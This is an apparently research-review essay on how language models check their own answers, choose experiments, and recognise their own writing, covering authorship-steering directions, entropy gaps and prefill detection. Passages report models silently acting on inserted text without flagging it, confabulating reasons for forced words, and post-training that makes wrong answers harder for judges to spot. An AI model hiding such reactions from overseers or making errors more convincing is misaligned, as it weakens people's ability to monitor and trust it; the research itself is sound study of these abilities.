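Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then checks its answers, accepting 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 20 points. Because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, the researchers also divide the gap by the room for improvement. Here that room is 60 points, so the relative gap is 20/60, or a third.

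The researchers tested only base models, to exclude the effects of post-training. On school arithmetic, the smallest models gained nothing by checking their answers. With a suitable method of checking, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment on tuned models, two of the three families no longer showed this pattern.

Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but filtering helped only some models. On four-by-four puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering added 17 points. Filtering did nothing for the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many worked checks of mathematics in pretraining but few of sudoku, so they may have lacked the skill to check it.

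The gap on Natural Questions, the test of factual knowledge, was below one point for every Qwen2 model. The team concluded that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found otherwise in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models only on plain statements of invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could supply the answer. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer much faster than the ability to check it.

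The two experiments measured different things, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer for the model to recognise, while Song and colleagues had the model check its own guesses. Those guesses may never include the right answer, and the errors among them are the ones the model rates most plausible. The factual gap also seems temporary. It appears when a model has seen a fact a few times and mostly closes after enough repetition.

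Real facts show the same pattern. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time, and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, and Alice is right. If the model's two judgments are independent, it accepts only Alice's score in 70% of such disputes (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's in 2.4% (0.20 × 0.12). In the remaining 27% or so, it accepts both scores or neither, which doesn't settle the dispute. When it accepts only one, that score is correct about 97% of the time.

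Models can also make mistakes when checking answers. After the researchers trained models on a changed version of a fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. The training data had never stated that the old answer was now wrong.

### What post-training does to checking

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why DG-DIFF didn't rise consistently with tuning. The researchers had 37 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, check their own answers and those of related models and other model families on nine datasets. They measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy, similar to the gap in the example above.

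Post-training improved the models' answers by an average of 8.2% in the Qwen2.5 family and 35.4% in Qwen3. It also made both families accept more of their own wrong answers, so they gained less from checking themselves. But they gained more from checking answers from other model families, especially Qwen3. A study of only a model's own answers, like Jiang and colleagues', could miss this improvement.

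One possible reason is that some post-trained models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but in only 1–2% of those from Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3. A wrong answer from Qwen3 has often already passed a check by the same model, so a second check adds little. Self-checking while writing can't explain why Qwen2.5 also gained less from checking itself after post-training. A bias towards familiar-looking answers may contribute, since the models accepted more wrong answers when the solver's answers resembled their own.

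Tuning changes the answers as well as the judge. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) follows two open models, Tülu and OLMo 2, through the stages of post-training and measures how well three other language models can tell the pair's right answers from their wrong ones. Accuracy rose sharply, by up to 56 points for Tülu on GSM8K. The judges' ability to tell right from wrong barely changed overall, but on GSM8K it peaked after supervised tuning and fell after DPO, mostly because wrong answers had become harder to spot. Preference training rewards answers that a judge likes, so it may well make mistakes more convincing too.

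Training models directly to judge answers seems to work. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), having the tuned model Qwen3-8B check its own answers did not improve them. Training it to solve problems made it only slightly better at checking. Training it as a checker nearly quadrupled its success rate on hard problems and raised it about tenfold on the hardest.

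Learning to check answers may also help a model solve problems more than learning to solve problems helps it check answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes Qwen2.5 models trained only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. They became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them, and the 7-billion-parameter version used about a quarter as many tokens. If models need separate practice at judging, there is less reason to expect tuned models to judge provenance well, since they have probably had very little practice at it.

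### Judges that reason first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can do the same before giving a verdict. The Qwen3 models can work with this reasoning switched on or off, so researchers can compare the same model as two kinds of judge. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did so on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. They showed each pair in both orders. These are the percentages that the 4-billion-parameter model judged correctly:

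| Category | Direct verdict | Direct verdict with a rubric | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1 | 78.5 | 96.1 |

Reasoning added about 10 points on average and less than doubled the computation. It helped most with reasoning problems and difficult chat. On safety, a written rubric worked better, probably because the right verdict depends on what a policy counts as a proper refusal, and a model can't work that out from the two answers. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 also gained about 10 points on average, but nearly all of the gain came from ordinary chat and reasoning problems. On difficult chat and safety, it stayed slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, even when it reasoned.

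Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little in safety and knowledge, and sometimes made the verdicts worse. In the cases the researchers examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps and hurt when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

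Zhang and colleagues point out that developers usually train open models to reason using problems with checkable answers, not judging tasks. The gains therefore come from models generalising from solving problems to judging answers, at least where judging involves working through a problem. Reasoning helps less where judging depends on remembering a fact. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 checked facts about as well with more reasoning as with less, but that more reasoning made the GPT models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

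### Choosing experiments

The benchmarks discussed so far have an answer key, but researchers must decide which experiments are worth running before anyone knows the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of this skill, often called research taste, on eight unpublished AI research tasks. The tested model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100, an AI processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

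Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert finishes the 40 hours with a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied widely between tasks. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so most recent progress has been in reaching a good result sooner.

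A high multiplier shows that a model is good at the whole cycle of proposing experiments and learning from them, but not that it judges better than it proposes. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were worse than experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

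The researchers also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results in the same run. They estimate that models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. This is a purer test of judgement, and progress on it has been gradual.

The standard tasks also make judging easier than it often is in research, because the model can see how each attempt scored on a validation set. On four tasks, the researchers withheld the scores and the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had been able to see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who couldn't.

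*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to separating proposing from choosing. Six models read recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them, and a separate system then attempted them all. A model's top-ranked experiment was more likely than a random pick to be the one that three model auditors valued most. But the study did not show that this ranking worked better than taking the experiment the model had written first. As with DG-DIFF, the models could produce worthwhile options, but there was little evidence that choosing among them added much.

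TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which is harder to score. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether models can pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs about AI safety, but the company estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels only 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from language models with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models fell well short of the research communities, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. Published papers are an imperfect standard, though, because a model gets no credit for proposing a good idea that nobody pursued.

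## Asking a model whether it wrote a text

A model can decide which of two answers is better by reading them, but it also has to know something about its own writing to say which one it wrote. It can't look this up, because a language model keeps no record of what it generated in other conversations.

A model shows explicit self-recognition when it answers such questions correctly because a text has the features of its own writing. But it can often also answer correctly by picking the longer text, if it usually writes more than people do, or the better text, if it writes better than the other authors in the test. If every other author is a person, the model only has to notice which text sounds like a chatbot. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, call this weaker ability discriminability. A strict test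 would compare a model's writing with texts of the same length and similar quality by other models.

### Pairs and single texts

In a paired test, researchers show the model two texts written for the same prompt and ask which one it wrote, so guessing scores 50%. They usually show each pair in both orders, because many models favour a particular position. In a single-text test, they show the model one text and ask for a yes or no answer on whether it wrote that text.

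Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng used both formats in 2024, with summaries written by people and by Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that the models had some ability to tell their own summaries from others, and that fine-tuning could make them very good at it.

Single texts are harder to judge because the model has nothing to compare the text with and has to decide how much evidence justifies a "yes". The scoring method therefore matters a great deal. Ackerman and Panickssery count how often "yes" is more probable for the model's text than for the other author's, not how often the answers are correct. Like an AUC, this measure can give a high score to a model that never answers "yes".

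### Llama 3 and its own writing

Ackerman and Panickssery tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and its base model. They used about 1,000 texts of each of four types: highlights of CNN articles, one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, answers about Wikipedia articles, and continuations of passages from Reddit, the EU AI Act and elsewhere. The prompts included the source text and the instructions the writer had received.

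In the paired tests, the tuned model could at first tell its own texts from people's in all four sets, and from other models' in every set but the continuations. The researchers then noticed that it was using length, since its CNN highlights, for instance, were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones. When they trimmed all the texts to the same number of characters, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its writing from that of other chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It could still tell its writing from people's, though mostly less well. It improved on the Wikipedia answers, because people had written the longer ones and length had been a misleading cue.

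Length may be more than a shortcut, though. The base model also used length, but it attributed the longer text to someone else even though it had written it. The tuned model correctly attributed the longer text to itself, so it may have learned in post-training that its answers tend to be long, which would be a small but real piece of self-knowledge.

These are the single-text scores against human writing, in percent, where chance is 50:

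| Texts | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN highlights | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| BBC one-sentence summaries | 61.0 | 50.3 |
| Answers about Wikipedia articles | 52.3 | 49.5 |
| Continuations | 65.8 | 48.5 |

The tuned model's score on the Wikipedia answers could easily be due to chance. The other three scores could not, but they are still modest. Even on the continuations, in about a third of cases the model was more likely to answer that it had written the person's text than its own.

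In another trial, the researchers removed the source text and the instructions. The tuned model scored 65.6% on the continuations of about 400 tokens, almost the same as before. On the BBC summaries of only 20 to 30 words, it fell to 40.6%, significantly worse than guessing. Because these summaries were so short, the model had apparently relied on which facts they took from the article rather than on style.

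Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the base model's failure to its lack of experience with its own outputs, which the tuned model acquired in post-training. This is plausible, but a base model often fails to treat a prompt as a question, and then it would score near 50% even if it could recognise its own outputs. Giving the base model some solved examples would help separate the two explanations.

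The tuned model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of the continuation pairs, 80% of the CNN pairs, 64% of the Wikipedia pairs and 54% of the BBC pairs, so always picking the text with the lower perplexity would have been almost perfect on the continuations. Yet when the other author was a person, the model's choices were almost uncorrelated with relative perplexity, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.06. The model's probabilities distinguished the texts far better than its answers did. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a related sign in the entropy of several tuned models.

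### A direction for claiming authorship

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a pattern in them that goes with claiming a text. They began with 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had judged confidently and correctly. They asked about each text again in a new format, with answers such as "Me" and "Someone else", and kept the 290 pairs for which the model got both texts right. The direction v is the difference between the average activations:

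v = average over the model's own texts − average over people's texts

They removed the parts of v that only reflected a preference for words such as "Yes" or "I", and scaled it to a length of 1. One can then change an activation h in two ways:

steering: h′ = h + αv

removal: h′ = h − (h·v)v

where α sets the strength and h·v measures how much of the direction is already present.

Steering in the middle layers, with α between about 3 and 6, made the model claim to have written every text, while steering the other way made it deny writing any. Removing the direction cut the share of texts it claimed from about 50% to under 30%, but had no effect on the base model or on unrelated two-choice questions. Adding the direction only to the tokens of the text being judged could also change the verdict. In the paired test, this made the model switch to whichever text had the direction added.

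The direction therefore affects what the model says about authorship, but it doesn't make the model more accurate, since steering produces false claims as readily as true ones. For example, a steered model said it had written a news report about election lawsuits, and answered "I am" when asked who Optimus Prime is.

It is also unclear how specific the direction is to this model. Warm, conversational texts, such as encouragement to take things one step at a time, activated it most, while irritable forum comments and technical prose activated it least. A direction that represented "sounds like a chat assistant" would behave in much the same way, and would explain why the model could reject text written by people but not text written by other assistants.

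The model also does not rely on this direction alone. Across the continuations, the correlation between how strongly a text activated the direction and how the model judged the text was only about 0.11 for the model's own texts and 0.13 for people's. Removing the direction from the texts' tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, compared with about 50% expected if removal had no effect.

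### Picking the best answer instead

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) adapts the security questions that banks use to confirm customers' identities. The team had ten tuned models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, write questions whose answers would help them recognise themselves. All ten answered the questions without knowing what they were for. Each model then tried to find its own answer among two, three or five. The team discarded answers that named a model or its developer, and varied the order of the rest.

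To compare tests with different numbers of options, the researchers assume that a model gives each answer a hidden score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers vary around 0 and scores for its own around X, both with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of picking its own answer out of two is then

P = Φ(X/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If X is 0, the model is guessing. If X is 1, it is right 76% of the time with two options and about 63% of the time with three, so a lower score with more options needn't mean a weaker ability.

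Some models did beat chance overall, but others scored well below 50%. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, so both usually picked Opus's answer. The ten models broadly agreed on whose answers to choose, and the ranking resembled public leaderboards. When the team asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written, the choices stayed much the same. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models chose the answer they judged best rather than identifying their own.

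They suggest that preference training may be responsible, because it teaches a model to write whatever people rate highly, so "mine" and "best" come to mean the same thing. They did not test this directly, but the shared ranking became much weaker when the two answers responded to unrelated questions, which is consistent with the models comparing quality.

Picking the best answer doesn't explain all of the successes. Many came from obvious habits. Llama 3 70B often opened by complimenting the user, and Opus often said that as an AI it couldn't help, then helped anyway. In answers limited to 100 words, Llama 3 70B chose its own 80% of the time when they began with such a preamble and 88% of the time when they contained a refusal. When the answers had neither, it still chose its own 67% of the time, and Opus did so 62% of the time. But these two were among the stronger models in the test, so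 a preference for good answers could explain some of these remaining successes.

Some questions let a particular model pick its own answer more than 90% of the time, but no more than five of the ten models exceeded 70% on any one question. Models also did no better on questions they had written themselves, so they seem to have been poor at predicting which questions would make their own answers recognisable.

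### Naming one model among ten

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then answered yes or no to whether it had written each text. In a separate task, it picked the author of each text from a list of all ten models.

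When the models picked an author from the list, they were right between 10.3% and 10.9% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts, so a program that always answered "GPT-4.1" would also score 10%, and this bias alone therefore does not explain the low accuracy. Accuracy was low because the guesses carried almost no information about which model had written each text.

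On the yes-or-no question, accuracy averaged 82.1% for short texts and 72.3% for long ones. Always saying "no" would have scored 90%, because nine texts in ten came from other models. But a model that scores below 90% may still be able to recognise its own writing. For example, a model that claimed 50 of its own 100 texts and 90 of the 900 others would be five times as likely to claim a text of its own as one of the others, yet its accuracy would be only 86%.

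The F1 score deals with this better. It combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of its own texts that the model claims:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The imaginary model would have an F1 score of 42%, and a model that always answered "yes" would score 18%. All ten real models scored below 30%. Several, including GPT-5 and Grok, almost never answered "yes".

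When asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten models always named the right family, while GLM called itself Claude half the time. Written reasoning from four of the models suggests that they went wrong because they tended to treat GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top models and to credit them with any good writing. GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name, reasoning that no such model had been released. It also attributed one of Gemini's texts to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", although Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model.

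Telling the models in advance which ten systems had written the texts barely helped. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim authorship, which would lower their scores even if the models could recognise their own writing.

### How far the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between the positive and negative findings comes from differences in whose writing the model had to distinguish from its own. Llama 3 8B took part in two of the studies. Ackerman and Panickssery found that, when texts were of equal length, it could tell its own from people's but hardly from other models'. Davidson and colleagues compared it only with other models, and it chose its own answer 55% of the time when no preamble or refusal identified it. The two results agree quite well. Bai and colleagues also used only texts by models, so their study can't contradict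 a finding about human writing, although they present it as a challenge to the earlier claims.

Scoring explains more of the difference, because a test that counts only the answers can easily miss a weak ability. Suppose a model has the ability that Llama 3 showed on the BBC summaries, where "yes" was more probable for its own text than for another 61% of the time. If its scores for the two kinds of text follow normal distributions with the same spread, and it says "yes" to 10% of other authors' texts, it will say "yes" to about 19% of its own. On a test like Bai and colleagues', with 100 of its own texts and 900 others, its accuracy would be 83%. Its F1 score would be 18%, no better than that of a model that always says "yes".

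Larger models can do much better at telling their own writing from people's. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries one at a time, 20 by the model and 20 by people, and it judged 90% of them correctly. It gave the answer "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones. With only 40 texts, the 90% figure is uncertain. The model was also almost as likely to answer "Me" for summaries by its own base model, and it rarely identified text it had written while playing a pirate as its own. It seems to have judged whether a text sounded like something it would normally write, rather than whether it had written it.

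Researchers disagree about whether the models of 2024 and 2025 could recognise their own writing among that of other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng thought some could, to a degree. Davidson and colleagues point out that the earlier study used fewer models and a single task with short, uniform outputs. The evidence from the larger studies is mostly negative. Ackerman and Panickssery argue that Llama 3's trouble telling its writing from that of other chat models is compatible with true self-recognition, because similar post-training makes such models write alike. That may explain the failure, but a model that can't tell its writing from GPT-4's has recognised a type of author rather than itself.

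### Teaching a model to answer correctly

The fine-tuning results of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggest that training on labelled examples helps models recognise their own texts, as expected if they merely lack practice at the question. But the labels identify which texts are the model's own. Success after fine-tuning therefore shows that the texts differ and that the model can learn the difference, without showing that it could recognise its own style beforehand.

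*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve how well models recognise their own text without changing their parameters. It used three tuned models of about 8 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. Each model was shown single answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and judged whether it had written them. Without the intervention, the models' average accuracy was 39.4%, 48.7% and 48.8%, all below the 50% expected from guessing.

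The method has four steps:

1. Run labelled texts through the model, some its own and some by another author, and record the final layer's activations at the last token.
2. Find the 64 directions that best summarise the activations for the model's own texts, V_own, and another 64 for the other author's, V_other.
3. For a new text with activations h, calculate how strongly h lies along each set, ‖V_ownᵀh‖ and ‖V_otherᵀh‖. The larger value decides the verdict.
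4. Push h towards the word for that verdict, so that the model outputs it.

Average accuracy rose to 83.25% for Qwen, 66.19% for Llama and 88.01% for DeepSeek. Zhou and colleagues describe this as awakening an awareness that the models already had. But a formula outside the model produces the verdict in the third step, and the fourth step only makes the model repeat it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the activations contain information about authorship than that the models learned to use it.

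Accuracy also depends on who the other author is. With the method applied, Qwen's accuracy was 99.5% against people, 94.3% against ChatGPT, 73.5% against the DeepSeek model and 65.7% against Llama. Human writing isn't always the easiest to rule out, since Llama's accuracy was 67.3% against people and 76.1% against ChatGPT.

The unaided models lose information when they have to express their answer in a single word, and tuning may never have taught them to connect "yes" and "no" with the features that distinguish their writing. Zhou and colleagues think the models fail because information is lost earlier, when they convert activations into word probabilities. That can't be the main reason, because a model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its final layer has activations, so the full set of probabilities can preserve nearly all of the information.

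### Models in 2026

Newer models have improved a great deal at a closely related task. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked five models which AI had written a text, without asking "Did you write this?" and without giving a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. Each judge had to list its evidence, with quotations, before naming the author. The table shows the percentage of texts for which it named the right lab or the exact model:

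| Judge | Right lab: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right lab: eight other labs' texts | Right lab: all texts | Exact model: all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 59.9 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 49.7 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 44.8 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 22.6 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 |

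The results for the three leading judges contrast sharply with those from 2025, when Bai and colleagues let their models name only the family in a small preliminary experiment and it did not seem to help. Fable now makes so few errors on texts from the three biggest labs that it must recognise almost all Claude texts as Anthropic's, and almost all GPT and Gemini texts as someone else's.

A model doesn't need special access to its own writing to recognise it. Gemini 4 Argon identifies the three labs about as well as Claude Opus 5.5, and the judges describe each lab's style in similar terms. They associate GPT with hedged claims and no comma before the last "and" in a list, Claude with dry wit and spaces around its dashes, and Gemini with strings of adjectives and invented sources. A model can use these habits, along with information about which lab made it, to infer that a text probably came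 from its own family. It would identify a competitor's text the same way.

Models also still tend to credit a few famous labs. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic, whoever had written the text. But some of these errors may reflect a real resemblance. The three leading judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, although Fable had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and the judges found Claude's dry wit in K3's texts far more often than in those of earlier Kimi models. A copied style can mislead any judge that relies on style, as with the models tuned on ChatGPT's conversations.

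In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models directly about their own writing, though the 18 models were older, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one of the benchmark's 15 tasks, a model had to choose which of two passages it was more likely to have written. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 on all 15 tasks. In a pilot, people scored 100% on the self-recognition task, but people can remember what they wrote.

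Even the best models in Desai and colleagues' study rarely identified the exact model version that wrote a text. Fable did so for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab. Overall, it was right 10.7% of the time, compared with about 3% for picking at random from the 34 models, but nearly all of its correct answers were for older models. People have had time to post those models' outputs online, labelled with the models' names, and later models can learn from them in pretraining. A new model's pretraining data can't include text written by the finished model, because that text doesn't exist yet, but developers could teach it to recognise its own version in post-training.

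## Signs of recognition inside tuned models

A model can react differently to its own writing, regardless of how it would answer "Did you write this?" For example, its next-token probabilities may be more concentrated after its own text than after someone else's.

Learning this difference is more useful to a tuned model than to a base model. In pretraining, a model predicts text by other writers, and its predictions don't affect what it reads next. But when a model writes an answer, each token it picks becomes part of its input. A model that detects it is continuing its own text can follow the plan behind that text instead of allowing for every kind of author.

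### Lower entropy on a model's own text

In experiments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, G. found that tuned models' entropy, a measure of how spread out their predictions are, drops sharply while they generate their own text. They measured each model's entropy on answers from different sources to 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. All five tuned models had their lowest entropy on their own text, often only a third or a quarter of their entropy on other text. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such gap.

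Low perplexity would have been less interesting, because a model tends to pick tokens it considers probable. Entropy doesn't depend on which token comes next, so it isn't automatically lower on a model's own text, as the base model shows. The effect also can't come from one chatbot's prose being easy for every model to predict, because each model had its lowest entropy on a different set of answers.

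The entropy gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. A nat is the unit of entropy measured with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model is in effect choosing among about 1.5 times as many options on the other text. Even a small gap can be a large ratio between the two entropies, because tuned models are nearly certain of most tokens and so have low entropy. For example, entropies of 0.15 and 0.5 nats differ by 0.35 nats, but the second is more than three times the first.

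The pair also followed the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training. The effect first appeared after supervised tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Preference training spread it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning made it larger. The effect of the first two stages is surprising because the model doesn't train on its own output in either. The researchers don't have a full explanation, but they suggest that tuning makes a model more confident about assistant-style text, so its answers contain fewer surprising tokens, which makes its next predictions more confident.

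### How surprise affects the next prediction

To test part of this idea, the researchers added a single token to a fixed text and measured how the entropy changed. They found that

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

H is the entropy before the new token, and ΔH is the change in entropy after the model reads it. S is the token's surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the token is sampled from the model's own predictions, S equals H on average, so (S − H)/H measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. The sensitivity a is how strongly entropy responds to this excess surprise, and β is the relative change in entropy when a token is exactly as surprising as expected.

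Suppose H is 1 nat, a is 0.3 and β is −0.2 (values chosen for illustration). A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of about 3 nats, so the relative change in entropy is 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4, and entropy rises to 1.4 nats. A token with a probability of 37% has a surprise of 1 nat, as expected, and entropy falls to 0.8 nats. If β were 0, entropy would be 1.6 nats after the first token and 1.0 after the second.

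The researchers fitted the formula to the tuned Llama 3.1 70B in 20 chats, and to both the tuned model and its base model on 50 web passages. The sensitivity a was similar in all three cases. The intercept β was strongly negative in the chats and close to zero on web text, even for the tuned model. Base models therefore already become less certain after a surprising token, and tuning seems to add a fall in entropy specific to chat. Some of that difference could come from position, because the researchers measured the chats at the start of the answer and the web text partway through a passage.

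Surprise also affects the model's next prediction. The team found activation patterns that track how surprising the latest token was, and pushing the activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction. Other patterns track entropy itself, but pushing these across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output's entropy in chats by only 0.04 nats. So a model can carry information about its own uncertainty that has almost no influence on its predictions.

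Part of the gap arises because another writer's text contains more tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and each of them keeps the model's entropy high. This can happen without the model having any concept of authorship.

### Answers that someone else began

A prefill is text that a user or researcher inserts at the start of a model's answer, which the model then continues as if it had written it. Researchers can use prefills to test whether a model reacts to a departure from its plan as well as to an unfamiliar style.

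The two researchers wrote eight pairs of requests, one open and one specific, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and the same request about haggis. When they sampled 50 answers to each open request, the tuned Llama kept returning to a few topics, while the base model's choices were more varied. They then took the first words of the tuned model's answer to the specific request, such as "Haggis is", and placed them after each request in the pair. The tuned model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open request, where it would probably have chosen another food, than after the specific one. This held for all eight topics, even though the opening words came from the tuned model in both cases. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because naming a topic narrows down what the answer could be about.

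The tuned Llama could also report prefills. The researchers told it that there was a 50% chance that they had written the start of its answer, and asked it to answer, then examine the answer and judge whether they had. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them later. To find out what the verdict depended on, the researchers waited until the model had finished an answer that began with the prefilled "Haggis is", then replaced the stored results for the open request with those for the request about haggis.

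After the swap, the model stopped reporting the prefill. Across the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse swap made the model label answers it had written freely as prefilled for all eight topics, though the timing that worked varied. Because the swap could work after the answer was complete, the verdict must partly depend on comparing the answer with what the model had stored about the request. In one case, the model explained its verdict by calling its opening more poetic than usual. Style can't be the whole explanation if the verdict changes while the answer stays the same.

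The researchers then split the effect of the swap into two parts. Applying only the part along the patterns for entropy and surprise did not change the verdict, while applying only the rest reproduced the full effect. The model's stated verdict and the entropy effect therefore depend on different internal processes, at least in this model and on these simple requests. If so, a model could show the entropy effect and still answer wrongly.

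Claude Opus 4.1 seems to make a similar comparison between an output and an earlier intention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the experimenter forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. It called the word an accident much less often if the experimenter had added the activation pattern for "bread" while it was reading the sentence, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the pattern after the forced reply had no such effect, so the model was apparently using its state from before the reply. The paper describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

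Longer prefills give a model more clues, but it still fails to detect most of these prefills. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first found everyday questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and asked the model whether any of its earlier output was a prefill. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged its own text. Its accuracy, averaged across inserted and genuine text, was 55% to 68%. With the most helpful instructions, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

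Opus 4.5 also often acted on a difference without reporting it. When the insertion was in an earlier turn, in 28% of cases the model went back to its usual preference without flagging the text. When the insertion began the answer itself, the model more often did the reverse, flagging the text but going along with it anyway in 28% of cases. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models flagged a prefill, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer.

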